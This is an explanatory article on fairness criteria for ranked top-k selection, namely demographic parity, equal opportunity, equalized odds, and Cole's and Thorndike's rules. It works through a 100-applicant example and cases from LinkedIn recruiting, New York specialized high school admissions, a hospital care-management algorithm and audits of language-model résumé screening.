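# Demographic parity and equal opportunity in ranked selection: definitions, constraints and trade-offs

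## Choosing the top candidates from a ranked list

Employers, schools and public agencies often have more candidates than places. A common way to choose is top-k selection, in which the selector scores every candidate, ranks them from highest to lowest, and takes the first k, where k is the number of places. In an example from *Generalizing Fair Top-k Selection* (2026), a college admissions officer gives each applicant an overall score based on school grades, an essay and the SAT, a standardised American entrance test, and admits the 500 with the highest scores.

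This kind of selection can have very different results for different groups, such as women and men or Black and white applicants. Researchers often judge the difference by one of two criteria. Demographic parity requires selecting the same share of every group, while equal opportunity requires selecting the same share of every group's qualified members. The two criteria often lead to different lists.

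### Recruiters, schools and care programmes

LinkedIn sells recruiters a search tool that takes the skills and experience a job needs and returns a ranked list of LinkedIn members. In *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search*, Behzad, Devic and colleagues audited the tool from outside and pieced together how it works from published technical accounts, some of them several years old. A search engine first retrieves members whose profiles match the query. Machine-learned models then score each member's relevance, and the recruiter sees the members in descending order of score, 25 to a page. As of 2019, LinkedIn also adjusted the sorted list so that its gender balance stayed close to that of the retrieved candidates. LinkedIn reports that more than 5.7 million hiring professionals at 1.1 million companies use its recruiting product, so even a small bias in the ordering affects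 many people.

New York City admits students to eight of its public high schools by a single test, the Specialized High Schools Admissions Test. According to NYC Public Schools' *Specialized High Schools*, the student with the highest score gets an offer from their first-choice school, then the student with the next highest score, and so on until all the seats are gone. A student whose first choice is full gets the next school on their list that still has a seat. In the 2026 round, the lowest admitted score was 561 at Stuyvesant High School and 495 at the Brooklyn Latin School.

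Health systems in the United States use ranked lists to choose patients for care-management programmes, which give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are limited, as Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) note in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, and the risk score used to rank patients is meant to identify those who would benefit most. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied patients at a large academic hospital that used a commercial algorithm to assign these scores. The hospital automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile for its programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

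### A fixed number of places

Top-k selection resembles classification, in which a program puts each person into a category such as "approve" or "refuse". Zehlike, Yang and Stoyanovich (2022), in their survey *Fairness in Ranking*, explain that the two differ because a classifier handles each person independently. A bank that lends to everyone whose predicted risk of default is under 5% could approve all its applicants or none of them, and approving one doesn't affect the next. In a ranking, a candidate can move up only if another moves down, so when there are k places, admitting one candidate means leaving out another.

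In New York, for example, Stuyvesant's cut-off of 561 is the score of the student who took the last seat, not a standard of fitness for the school set in advance. It would have been lower if fewer high scorers had wanted to go there. A student with 555 missed the school because of what other students scored, and NYC Public Schools gives families this explanation. When candidates tie at the cut-off, the rule for breaking ties can change how many members of a group get in.

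Whether the order within the first k matters depends on what happens next. Zehlike and colleagues use the term "set selection" for cases where it does not matter. The care programme comes close to this, because every patient above the 97th percentile went forward automatically, whatever their exact rank. In New York the order determines who goes to which school. In recruiter search it may determine whether anyone looks at a candidate. In LinkedIn's own account of its method, *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems*, Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi (2019) note that showing a candidate earlier or later could significantly affect the recruiter's response. A recruiter also chooses how far down to read, so k varies from one search to the next.

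### Being qualified, the recorded label and the score

A qualified candidate is one who has the outcome the selector wants. Examples are a person who can do the job, a student who would keep up at the school, or a patient who needs the care. The selector usually cannot observe this outcome when choosing, and relies on a score instead. Many scores come from a model that learned to predict a label, which is the recorded outcome. Much of the argument about fairness in ranking comes from differences between the actual outcome, the label and the score.

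*FA*IR* (2017), a paper on fair top-k ranking, treats the score as a summary of a candidate's fitness for the task and acknowledges that it may already be biased against a group. The choice of score can also reorder the candidates completely. In an example from Zehlike and colleagues, one of eight college applicants comes first on the sum of school grades and two SAT results, ties for first on predicted performance in science and mathematics, and ties for last on predicted performance in the humanities. According to Behzad and colleagues, LinkedIn's relevance score combines estimates of whether a person is qualified and whether they are willing to respond. A well-qualified engineer who seems happy in her present job can therefore rank below a less qualified one who seems likely to reply.

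The care programme is the best-documented case of a label measuring the wrong thing. The programme was meant for patients with great health needs, but the algorithm's developers had trained it to predict medical costs. The choice was understandable, since sicker people generally cost more and insurance records measure cost well. The algorithm also predicted costs about equally accurately for Black and white patients. But Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients cost on average $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. They attribute the gap to unequal access to care and to how the health system treats Black patients. As a result, Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile of risk scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

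The researchers then trained new models on the hospital's data, changing only the label. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. None of these models used race as an input.

Giving a model more predictors does not necessarily correct for a bad label. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used a synthetic version of the same data to train two models to predict cost. The larger model used 150 predictors, including past spending and demographic details, while the smaller one used 128, all about current health. At every programme size, the smaller model would have enrolled more patients who had at least three chronic diseases in the following year. The extra predictors led the larger model to favour patients who would be expensive, who were not always those in most need.

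In New York, the dispute over specialized high school admissions is about whether the test score identifies qualified students. Gould (2026), in *Councilmembers make new push to improve diversity at NYC specialized high schools*, quotes Mayor Zohran Mamdani's view that "a single test does not reflect the aptitude of students across the city". The test's defenders call it an objective measure and a strong predictor of success at these demanding schools. Admissions figures cannot settle the dispute because they record only students' scores and who was admitted, not how the rejected students would have done.

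### What the counts can tell

The pool is everyone the selector chooses from, and who is in it affects every figure that follows. On LinkedIn, the pool for a search is the members the search engine retrieves, so anyone it misses cannot benefit from the ranking. In New York, the pool is the students who took the test. Black students make up 19% of the city's public-school students but 17.2% of the test-takers.

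A group's selection rate is the share of its members in the pool who are selected. The New York rates follow from the counts in *Data Shows Significantly Low Black Student Admissions*, a report by the Journal of Blacks in Higher Education. For entry in autumn 2026, 26,123 students took the test. Of the 4,504 who were Black, 140 received offers, a selection rate of 3.1%. The other 21,619 test-takers received about 3,860 of the roughly 4,000 offers, a selection rate of about 18%. News reports more often give the Black share of all offers, 3.5%, which divides the 140 offers by the total number of offers instead of the number of Black test-takers.

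Checking demographic parity requires only counts like these. Checking equal opportunity also requires the number of qualified people in each group, which nobody has for New York. A fictional pool, where that number is assumed, can illustrate both.

### A pool of 100 applicants

Suppose an employer has 20 places and 100 applicants, 60 from group A and 40 from group B. Thirty of the applicants from A are qualified, as are 10 of those from B. The employer ranks all 100 by score, ignoring group, and selects the top 20. The 20 selected are all qualified, with 17 from A and 3 from B.

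Besides the selection rate, three other rates describe the result:

- The base rate is the share of a group in the pool that is qualified.
- The true positive rate, also called recall, is the share of a group's qualified members whom the employer selects.
- Precision is the share of a group's selected members who are qualified.

| | Group A | Group B | Whole pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 60 | 40 | 100 |
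| Qualified | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Selected | 17 | 3 | 20 |
| Selected and qualified | 17 | 3 | 20 |
| Base rate | 30/60 = 50% | 10/40 = 25% | 40% |
| Selection rate | 17/60 = 28.3% | 3/40 = 7.5% | 20% |
| True positive rate | 17/30 = 56.7% | 3/10 = 30% | 50% |
| Precision | 17/17 = 100% | 3/3 = 100% | 100% |

The ranking satisfies neither demographic parity nor equal opportunity. An applicant from A is almost four times as likely to get a place as an applicant from B, and a qualified applicant from A is almost twice as likely to get one as a qualified applicant from B. But an auditor who looked only at the people hired would find no fault, because they are all qualified. There are 40 qualified applicants for 20 places, so 20 of them would miss out even with a perfect score. With this one, 13 of the 30 qualified applicants from A and 7 of the 10 from B miss out.

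The four rates are tied together. In any group,

selection rate × precision = base rate × true positive rate,

because both sides equal the number of selected, qualified members divided by the size of the group. For A this gives 28.3% × 100% = 50% × 56.7%, and for B it gives 7.5% × 100% = 25% × 30%. With precision equal, the gap in selection rates splits into two factors. A's selection rate is 3.8 times B's. A factor of 2 comes from the base rates, since qualified people are twice as common among A's applicants. The remaining factor of 1.9 comes from the true positive rates, since the score places B's qualified applicants lower than A's. The counts do not reveal why it does so. B's qualified applicants might be less outstanding on average, or the score might understate them, as predicted cost understated the needs of Black patients.

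The fixed number of places also links the two groups' selection rates, since 60 times A's rate plus 40 times B's must equal 20. Each additional place for B means rejecting one applicant from A who would otherwise have been hired, which raises B's selection rate by 2.5 percentage points and lowers A's by about 1.7.

The employer could leave this list as it is, or change it to equalise the selection rates or the true positive rates. The right choice depends on how many places each criterion would give to B, how limits on the make-up of the list would secure those places, and how much the change would reduce the quality of the selection and its fairness to individual applicants. It also depends on whether the law requires or even allows such a change.

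## Demographic parity: equal selection rates

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, write demographic parity as an equality between two probabilities. For groups A and B it is

P(selected | A) = P(selected | B),

where P(selected | A) is the probability that a member of A gets a place. Once the selection is over, this is simply A's selection rate. Researchers also call the criterion statistical parity, or independence, because a candidate's chance of a place does not depend on their group.

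The employer has places for 20 of the 100 applicants, so parity requires taking a fifth of each group: 12 of the 60 from A and 8 of the 40 from B. Ranking by score alone gave 17 and 3, so parity moves five places from A to B. Group A, which makes up 60% of the applicants, then gets 60% of the places. The formula leaves out qualifications and does not specify which 12 or which 8 applicants the employer should take, and most arguments for and against parity start from these omissions.

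### Measuring the gap

Exact equality is often out of reach because places come in whole numbers. With 21 places, parity would call for 12.6 people from A and 8.4 from B. Auditors therefore measure how far apart the rates are, as a difference or as a ratio:

difference = A's selection rate − B's selection rate

ratio = B's selection rate ÷ A's selection rate

Ranking by score alone gave selection rates of 28.3% and 7.5%, a difference of 20.8 percentage points and a ratio of 0.26. Perfect parity means a difference of 0 and a ratio of 1. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) uses the difference and allows it to reach a small tolerance, ε. The four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in US employment law, uses the ratio.

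The two measures can disagree badly when places are scarce. Suppose 600 people from A and 400 from B apply for 20 places, and all 20 go to A. The rates are 3.3% and 0%, so the selection would meet a tolerance of five percentage points even though it shut B out completely. The ratio is 0, which makes the exclusion plain. But ratios can change a lot when the counts are small. If the employer in the running example had taken one more person from B and one fewer from A, the ratio would have risen from 0.26 to 0.38. It is safest to report the counts as well.

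A third version allows for differences that have an acceptable explanation. *Group Fairness Metrics*, an online text, calls it conditional demographic parity and credits the idea to Kamiran and colleagues. Women may earn less than men on average because many of them work fewer hours, for example, and a fairer comparison might be between women and men who work the same hours. In selection, the rates must be equal at every level of some legitimate factor L:

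P(selected | A, L = l) = P(selected | B, L = l) for every value l.

Suppose L is previous experience, which 40 of A's applicants and 20 of B's have. The employer takes 30% of the experienced applicants from each group, 12 from A and 6 from B, and 5% of the inexperienced ones, one from each. A gets 13 places and B gets 7. The overall selection rates are 21.7% and 17.5%, but the difference in experience accounts for the whole gap.

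Whether this comparison is fair depends on whether the factor is legitimate. If B's applicants lack experience because other employers unfairly rejected them, comparing only applicants with equal experience reproduces that exclusion in the new list.

### Which pool to compare with

Twelve and eight are the right numbers only if the applicants are the right pool. Suppose the employer recruits in a town with 5,000 working-age residents from each group, and that the job requires a certificate which 35 of A's applicants and 15 of B's hold. Parity then has three different answers:

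| Comparison pool | Members of A | Members of B | Places for A | Places for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working-age residents | 5,000 | 5,000 | 10 | 10 |
| Applicants | 60 | 40 | 12 | 8 |
| Applicants with the certificate | 35 | 15 | 14 | 6 |

The original list, with 17 from A and 3 from B, fails on all three, but a list with 14 from A and 6 from B would pass or fail depending on the pool.

Comparing with residents can reveal that people from B aren't applying, perhaps because they expect a refusal, but it also makes the employer answerable for things outside its control, such as schools. Comparing with certificate holders leaves out people the employer could not hire, but it doesn't test whether the certificate is needed. Here the certificate requirement rules out 25 people from each group, which is 42% of A's applicants and 63% of B's. If the job can be done without the certificate, the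 requirement excludes a larger share of B's applicants unnecessarily.

Applicants are the easiest group to count, but an employer can influence who applies. If its advertising had put off 29 of B's 40 applicants and it had still hired 17 people from A and 3 from B, B's selection rate would be 3 out of 11, or 27.3%, which is close to parity with A's 28.3%. Outreach can lower B's selection rate if it encourages many more people from B to apply and the employer hires only a few of them.

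Geyik and colleagues let whoever runs the search choose the desired make-up of a list, which can come from a baseline population, a legal mandate or a voluntary commitment. In their example, the baseline is the people qualified for the search, 32,000 men and 48,000 women, so men should make up 40% of the results. If 20 of the first 100 results are men, their share is half the target.

The choice of reference population sometimes makes little difference. In 2026, Black students received 140 offers from New York's specialized high schools. Parity would have meant about 690 offers based on their share of test-takers, or about 760 based on their share of all public-school students.

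### The case for equal rates

In *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026) write that many legal and professional frameworks have adopted parity because it needs no record of who is qualified. They nevertheless recommend examining base rates before relying on parity, since unequal base rates make it conflict with criteria that take the true outcome into account. The advice is sensible, but following it removes part of parity's advantage, because working out a base rate requires counting qualified people.

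Where records exist, they may be wrong. Foulds and Pan, in *Are Parity-Based Notions of AI Fairness Desirable?*, note that annotators' prejudices can affect labels that rest on human judgement, such as whether a résumé is a good match for a job advertisement. Suppose 20 of B's applicants can do the job but biased ratings put the number at 10. Any criterion that counts qualified people starts from the wrong figure, while parity gives B eight places either way. Parity protects only the division of places between groups from this error. The employer still needs a score to choose the eight, and a bad score, like predicted cost in the care programme, will pick the wrong people within each group.

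Leaving group membership out of the data does not guarantee equal treatment either. *Classification*, a textbook chapter on fairness and machine learning, explains that many features, each weakly correlated with gender, can together reveal it quite accurately. Visits to the website Pinterest were one such feature in the United States. A selector can therefore favour men without recording anyone's gender. Comparing selection rates reveals the disparity whatever information produced it, and Dwork and colleagues acknowledge this advantage of parity, though they are otherwise critical of it.

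Some defenders of demographic parity treat representation as a goal in itself. Foulds and Pan distinguish predicting who will do well from deciding who should receive a benefit. They argue that even an accurate prediction of a student's college grades may not be a fair basis for admission if poverty and racism have lowered those grades. They borrow an image from a 1965 speech by President Lyndon Johnson, in which a runner with shackled legs is still forty yards behind his opponent when the shackles are removed halfway through the race. According to *On Formalizing Fairness in Prediction with Machine Learning* (2017), the largest practical use of this kind of group fairness, by number of people affected, is affirmative action in India and the United States. The paper also gives the standard objections to this kind of fairness, which are that it is not meritocratic and reduces efficiency.

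Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2020), in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, ask when past injustice justifies parity. They distinguish a person's potential at birth, the abilities the person later develops, and the measurements a selector sees. Unequal schooling can open a gap between potential and ability, and a biased test can open one between ability and measurement. Hertweck and colleagues argue that equal potential between groups, combined with a gap produced by injustice or mismeasurement, is neither necessary nor sufficient for requiring parity.

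In their example of parity without injustice, rescue drones respond to a flood. The drones would save more lives in a crowded city, where most of the "orange" group lives, than in the suburbs, where most of the "green" group lives. A system that maximised the number of rescues might give an orange resident ten times a green resident's chance of being saved. Even if no injustice led the groups to live where they do, Hertweck and colleagues think fairness calls for equal chances, because everyone equally deserves to be saved. They would balance this against the number of lives saved, and they admit that the example is not their most robust. The example supports parity in hiring only to the extent that applicants have an equal claim to a job regardless of how well they would do it, which few employers would accept. It is more persuasive for basic services.

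### Care for one group and chance for the other

Suppose the employer takes A's 12 highest scorers, all of them qualified, and picks eight applicants from B at random. Both selection rates are 20%, so parity holds. But only a quarter of B's applicants are qualified, so the eight will include two qualified people on average, and about one draw in 13 will include none. Qualified applicants from B lose places to unqualified ones, and the employer gets a weaker workforce.

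Hardt, Price and Srebro think this can happen without ill will, when a model has little or no training data about one group and so cannot separate its strong candidates from its weak ones. Dwork and colleagues describe a cynical version, which they call a self-fulfilling prophecy, where the selector deliberately picks unqualified members of a group and later cites their failure as a reason not to select the group again. They report that something similar apparently happens in hiring, where firms under audit interview enough minority candidates but take less care to invite the best ones. *This Thing Called Fairness* (2019) makes the same complaint about a selector who applies a different and arbitrary rule to women.

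Defenders of parity reply that it gives an employer no reason to choose badly, since the employer can meet it by taking the eight highest scorers from B. Whenever LinkedIn's re-ranking method needs another member of a group, it likewise takes the one with the best remaining score. Dwork and colleagues themselves propose a procedure that keeps parity between groups while requiring similar treatment for similar people within each group. *On the (In)Compatibility between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness* (2024) combines parity with the best available predictive performance in a single definition, which it treats as a stronger criterion than parity alone.

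This answers the objection about the cynical selector but only partly answers the one about the ignorant selector. If the score is no better than chance within B, taking B's top eight amounts to choosing eight applicants at random. The employer would need better information about B's applicants, but parity gives it no incentive to collect any, since the selection rates are already equal. The objection therefore shows that equal rates are not sufficient for fairness, but leaves open whether they are necessary.

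### When the groups really differ

Hertweck and colleagues' other example concerns a severe congenital disorder. Babies in both groups start with the same risk, but poverty caused by discrimination forces more green mothers to live near polluting factories, and more of their babies develop the disorder. Doctors can prevent it by treating the mother during pregnancy, but the treatment causes recurrent migraines. Suppose a perfect test finds 20 cases in 1,000 green pregnancies and 10 in 1,000 orange ones. Treating only those 30 mothers breaks demographic parity, because the treatment rates are 2% for the green group and 1% for the orange group. Although injustice caused this gap, equalizing the rates would only harm people. Raising the orange rate to 2% would mean treating ten mothers needlessly, and lowering the green rate to 1% would leave ten green babies with the disorder.

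A defender can answer that parity is for benefits that everybody wants, such as jobs, whereas this treatment harms anyone who doesn't need it. Hertweck and colleagues anticipate that answer and reply that a place at a university that is too demanding may also harm the student. A better defence uses conditional parity, with the diagnosis as the legitimate factor. Doctors treat all affected pregnancies in both groups and no others, so the treatment rates for each diagnosis are equal between the groups. But this works only because doctors can test who needs treatment, and parity's great advantage was that it didn't require such knowledge.

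Hardt, Price and Srebro generalize the objection. If base rates differ between groups, parity rules out even a perfect predictor, one that selects every qualified person and no one else. In the running example, this predictor would select 30 people from A and 10 from B, for selection rates of 50% and 25%.

The objection is weaker when the number of places is fixed. With only 20 places, parity requires 12 people from A and eight from B, and the employer could fill them all with qualified people because B has 10. To do so, the employer would need a score good enough to find eight of those 10. In general, parity allows a fully qualified list as long as the overall selection rate (here 20%) is no higher than the lowest base rate (here 25%). With 40 places, the conflict is unavoidable. Parity would give B 16 places, at least six of which would go to unqualified people, while six qualified applicants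 from A missed out.

### Steered talent and targeted subsets

In one of two further counterexamples from Dwork and colleagues, a minority's culture steers its most talented students into science and engineering, while the majority's steers its most talented into finance. An organisation that knows only the majority's habits looks for people with an economics background. It can select both groups at equal rates and still miss the minority's best candidates. Defenders of parity can fairly reply that the organisation would make the same mistake without it, and that the remedy is to learn how to recognise talent in each group, which parity permits.

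The other counterexample is harder to answer. An advertiser shows an advertisement to equal shares of two groups, but chooses minority members who are likely to want the product and majority members who are very unlikely to. The selection rates are equal even though the advertiser used opposite criteria for the two groups. In hiring, an employer could likewise satisfy demographic parity while giving all eight of B's places to men, so that no women in B are selected.

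One remedy is to require parity for combinations of traits as well, such as every pairing of gender and age group, which Geyik and colleagues' method allows. But each subgroup soon has very few places. If half of each group are women, the 20 places divide into 6, 6, 4 and 4. Adding three age bands makes 12 subgroups, with fewer than two places each on average. Nor would any list of subgroups cover the advertiser's trick, because "people likely to want the product" is not a demographic category. Dwork and colleagues would deal with the trick by requiring similar treatment for similar individuals.

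Foulds and Pan quote a blog post in which Hardt concedes that parity is "not unreasonable" for some applications but calls any paper that adopts it as a general measure of fairness "fundamentally flawed". In *Group Fairness*, Räz (2021) re-examines the arguments of Dwork and colleagues and of Hardt, Price and Srebro, and finds the case against parity "rather weak". Räz has a point about the examples above, since most of them show only that a selector can meet parity and still behave badly. The exception is the disorder example, in which the equal rates themselves cause the harm.

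### An audit of language models that screen résumés

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, measured selection rates for 14 large language models. They created four pairs of fictitious applicants for each of 6,006 real US postings for entry-level jobs, or 24,024 pairs. The applicants in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender. Only their names differed, with one distinctively Black and the other distinctively white. Each model acted as a hiring manager, saw one applicant at a time, and answered yes or no to a callback. A second test compared male and female applicants on 13 of the models, using 48,048 pairs.

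The only model from 2023, GPT-3.5-turbo, favoured white names. Of the 13 newer models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 percentage points, and four showed no clear gap. Some of the results show how much the overall callback rate matters (the ratios here are approximate, worked out from the overall rate and the gap):

| Model | Comparison | Overall callback rate | Gap in percentage points | Ratio |
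|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Race | 91% | 2.1, favouring white names | 0.98 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Race | 42% | 3.0, favouring Black names | 0.93 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Race | 78% | 0.1, not significant | 1.00 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Gender | 25% | 5.8, favouring women | 0.79 |

The applicants in each pair are identical, so unequal base rates cannot explain these gaps, though they might in a real pool. Unlike in top-k selection, the models could answer yes for any number of applicants. The gaps might be larger or smaller if the models had to rank the applicants and choose a few.

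Equal selection rates can also hide many unequal decisions. GPT-oss-120b showed no clear racial gap, but it called back only the white-named applicant in 1,382 pairs and only the Black-named applicant in 1,421, so the name made a difference in about 12% of all pairs. These decisions almost cancelled out across the groups, but in each of these pairs one applicant missed a callback that someone with an identical résumé got.

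Results also depend on how a model is tested. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) cite an earlier study in which adding realistic context to the prompt produced interview-rate gaps of up to 12 percentage points in favour of Black and female candidates. In their own experiment, they gave models male and female versions of 2,484 résumés and asked for a salary estimate. GPT-4o-mini, acting as a recruiter, estimated salaries $899 higher on average for the male versions, partly because of wording the researchers had added, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. In Gao and colleagues' audit, the same model called women back 1.9 percentage points more often than men, so an employer who checked only callback rates would have missed the gap in salary estimates.

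## Equal opportunity: equal chances for the qualified

Equal opportunity compares only the qualified members of each group. Hardt and colleagues define it as

P(selected | A, qualified) = P(selected | B, qualified).

Each side is a group's true positive rate, so the criterion requires that a person who would do the job well has the same chance of getting it in either group. Ranking by score alone does not meet this criterion in the running example, where the rates are 56.7% for A and 30% for B. The pool has 40 qualified applicants for 20 places, so if the employer hires only qualified people, the rates can be equal only at 50%, which gives 15 places to A and 5 to B. This moves two places from A to B from the score ranking, while demographic parity moves five, so a list of only qualified people cannot satisfy both criteria in this example.

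The definition places no condition on unqualified applicants. Hardt and colleagues also offer a stricter criterion, equalized odds, which requires equal chances for them too:

P(selected | A, unqualified) = P(selected | B, unqualified).

The share of a group's unqualified members who get places is its false positive rate. When every hire is qualified, this rate is zero in both groups, so the list of 15 and 5 satisfies equalized odds as well. The two criteria come apart when the employer makes mistakes. Suppose the score is less accurate for B, and compare two possible lists, each with 16 qualified people:

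| | Places for A | Places for B | True positive rates (A, B) | False positive rates (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First list | 13 (12 qualified) | 7 (4 qualified) | 40%, 40% | 3.3%, 10% |
| Second list | 14 (12 qualified) | 6 (4 qualified) | 40%, 40% | 6.7%, 6.7% |

Both lists satisfy equal opportunity, but only the second satisfies equalized odds. An unqualified applicant from A could object to the first list, because unqualified applicants from B had three times the chance of a job. But the second list only replaces an unqualified person from B with an unqualified person from A, which helps neither the qualified applicants nor the employer. Equalized odds makes more sense where a wrong selection harms the person selected, such as when a patient is given unnecessary medical treatment.

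### A separate cut-off for each group

Hardt and colleagues achieve equal opportunity by applying a different cut-off to each group, without changing the score. They use past data on each person's score, group and outcome to work out what share of a group's qualified members score above any given cut-off. Lowering the cut-off raises this share, the true positive rate, so they can choose a cut-off for each group that yields any desired rate.

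A fixed number of places adds a second condition. In 1973 the testing researcher Nancy Cole, in *Bias in Selection*, proposed the same criterion and showed how to meet both conditions by trial and error. Applied to the running example, and assuming that everyone above the cut-offs is qualified, the procedure is:

1. Choose a trial rate, say 40%.
2. Find the score in each group that 40% of its qualified members exceed. This selects 12 people from A and 4 from B.
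3. Add up the places. The total is 16, which is too few.
4. Try a higher rate. At 60% the groups get 18 and 6, which is too many, and at 50% they get 15 and 5, which fills the 20 places.

The 16th and 17th people in A's ranking lose their places to the fourth and fifth in B's, who have lower scores. The order within each group stays the same.

Equalized odds is harder to achieve because a single cut-off determines both a group's true positive rate and its false positive rate. Cut-offs that equalise true positive rates across groups usually leave false positive rates unequal. Hardt and colleagues solve this by giving a group two cut-offs. Everyone above the upper one is selected, everyone below the lower one is rejected, and those in between are selected at random with a set probability. The result is only as accurate as the score is for the group whose outcomes the score predicts worst.

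"Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning" tested equal opportunity and equalized odds on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, covering four racial groups. Borrowers counted as qualified if they did not fall 90 days behind on any account over the next 18 to 24 months. With one cut-off for everybody, qualified Black borrowers were much less likely to get a loan than qualified white or Asian borrowers. Equal opportunity removed that gap and kept 92.8% of the lender's maximum profit, while equalized odds kept 80.2%. The lender could make any number of loans, so these percentages do not apply when the number of places is fixed.

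### Who bears the cost of a weak score

A score is often less accurate for a small group because it is based on fewer past cases. A lender that maximises profit may then turn away most of the group, including people who would have repaid. Under equal opportunity, the lender must lower the group's cut-off until it accepts enough of the qualified members, and it then accepts some unqualified ones too. In the running example, B gets five places when the score is accurate. On the first of the two lists above, it gets seven, three of which go to people who cannot do the job.

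Hardt and colleagues count this as an advantage because the errors then harm the employer or lender, which can reduce them by collecting better information, instead of applicants, who can do nothing about them. But the arrangement also favours unqualified members of the poorly predicted group, so a qualified applicant from A can lose a place to one of them because the employer lacks good information.

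Equalizing true positive rates also does not explain why they differed before. Hardt and colleagues construct two cases. In one, the best predictor of repayment uses a stand-in for race, such as the languages a person speaks at home. In the other, it uses only the person's wealth, which directly affects repayment and differs between groups. Most people would object more to the first predictor, but the two cases can produce exactly the same statistics for group, score and outcome. Any test based only on those statistics must therefore produce the same result for both. Hardt and colleagues recommend using the criterion to find possible problems and do not regard passing it as proof of fairness.

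Chance also affects the result when the groups are small. A lottery among the 40 qualified applicants would treat both groups the same, but it would give B exactly five places only 28% of the time, and three or fewer about 14% of the time. A single list with 17 from A and 3 from B is therefore weak evidence against the score, though the same result year after year would be strong evidence.

Xue, Sun and Yurochkin (2023), in *Calibrated Data-Dependent Constraints with Exact Satisfaction Guarantees*, prove that a model tuned to just meet a fairness limit on past data will break that limit in the wider population about half the time, even when the sample is large. They propose tuning the model to a stricter limit, with a margin that makes a breach as unlikely as the user wants. An employer that sets cut-offs from last year's applicants needs a similar margin.

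### Cole's rule and Thorndike's rule

The modern criterion repeats an older one, which Hutchinson and Mitchell (2018), in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*, trace to a debate that followed the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, when researchers began to ask whether employment and college entrance tests discriminated against Black candidates. In an early answer, T. Anne Cleary called a test biased if its predictions were consistently too high or too low for some group. On this view, a fair selector takes the people with the highest predicted performance, using a separate prediction formula for each group if necessary.

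Cole objected that this penalises groups whose performance is hard to predict. When test scores predict a group's performance poorly, even a high scorer's predicted performance is close to the group's average, so members of that group need higher scores to get in. Cole thought greater uncertainty should, if anything, lower the cut-off.

Robert Thorndike had already proposed a different rule in 1971, under which places go to the groups in proportion to their qualified members. If half of one group and 80% of another would succeed, the groups' selection rates should stand in the ratio 50 to 80. Cole's rule of 1973 looks similar, but it counts only the places that go to qualified people. For each group, the rules equalise these quantities:

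Thorndike: selected ÷ qualified

Cole: selected and qualified ÷ qualified

The second quantity is the true positive rate. It equals the first quantity multiplied by the group's precision, which is the share of its selected members who are qualified. If precision is the same in both groups, a list that satisfies one rule also satisfies the other. If precision differs, no list that selects any qualified people can satisfy both.

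When everyone selected is qualified, both rules give A 15 places and B 5. With the less accurate score for B, they part ways. Suppose that A's top 15 include 14 qualified people and B's top 5 include 3:

| | Thorndike's rule | Cole's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Places for A | 15 (14 qualified) | 13 (12 qualified) |
| Places for B | 5 (3 qualified) | 7 (4 qualified) |
| Selected ÷ qualified (A, B) | 50%, 50% | 43.3%, 70% |
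| True positive rate (A, B) | 46.7%, 30% | 40%, 40% |
| Precision (A, B) | 93.3%, 60% | 92.3%, 57.1% |

Under Thorndike's rule, a qualified applicant from B has a much lower chance of selection than one from A, because unqualified people take two of B's five places. An employer could give all five of B's places to unqualified people and still comply, so the rule shares a weakness of demographic parity. In its favour, it requires only the number of qualified people in each group, which an employer might estimate from a survey or a register of licences. Cole's rule also requires the number of qualified people selected from each group.

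The distinction still matters in practice. Geyik and colleagues say that LinkedIn's re-ranking method can deliver equal opportunity if the operator chooses the right target make-up for the list. But if the target is the make-up of the qualified candidates, the method delivers Thorndike's rule. True positive rates will be equal only if the score identifies qualified people equally well in every group.

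In 1976 Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick added the condition on unqualified candidates, which makes their version the same as equalized odds. According to Hutchinson and Mitchell, work on such definitions then nearly stopped. Researchers had many rules but no agreed way to choose among them, and several had concluded that the choice depended on values they could not derive from statistics. Looking back in 2001, Cole called the results "ultimately disappointing".

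### Rejected candidates who would have succeeded

The main weakness of equal opportunity is that it requires knowing who is qualified. Cole assumed that the relationship between scores and success was already known from past experience, at every score and in each group. Employers rarely have that knowledge. Hutchinson and Mitchell credit Robert Guion with recognising in 1966 that an employer sees whether a candidate succeeds only after selecting them.

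A year after hiring 17 people from A and 3 from B, the employer in the running example knows that all 20 are doing well. It doesn't know how the 80 people it rejected would have done, and they include 13 qualified applicants from A and 7 from B. If it counts only the 20 people it hired as qualified, it calculates a true positive rate of 100% for both groups (17 out of 17 and 3 out of 3), and the list appears to satisfy equal opportunity.

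To find the real rates, the employer would have to try out some of the people it would normally reject. Suppose it gave trial periods to 10 randomly chosen rejected applicants from each group. On average, about three from A and two from B would succeed, which would suggest that it had missed about 13 qualified people from A and 7 from B. But one extra success in B's trial would raise the second estimate from 7 to 11. A reliable answer would take many more trials, most of which would fail. Credit is an easier case, because a credit bureau can often see whether an applicant refused by one lender has repaid others.

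### When the label is wrong

Outcome records can mislead even when they cover everyone. Suppose the employer relies on ratings from supervisors who, through bias, rate only 6 of B's 10 qualified people as qualified. The original list, with 17 from A and 3 from B, now appears to have true positive rates of 56.7% for A and 50% (3 of 6) for B. An auditor would find a gap of less than 7 percentage points, when the real gap is nearly 27. The better the employer equalised the rates on these records, the more closely it would reproduce the supervisors' bias. Hardt and colleagues acknowledge this danger and advise examining how the outcome was measured before applying their criterion.

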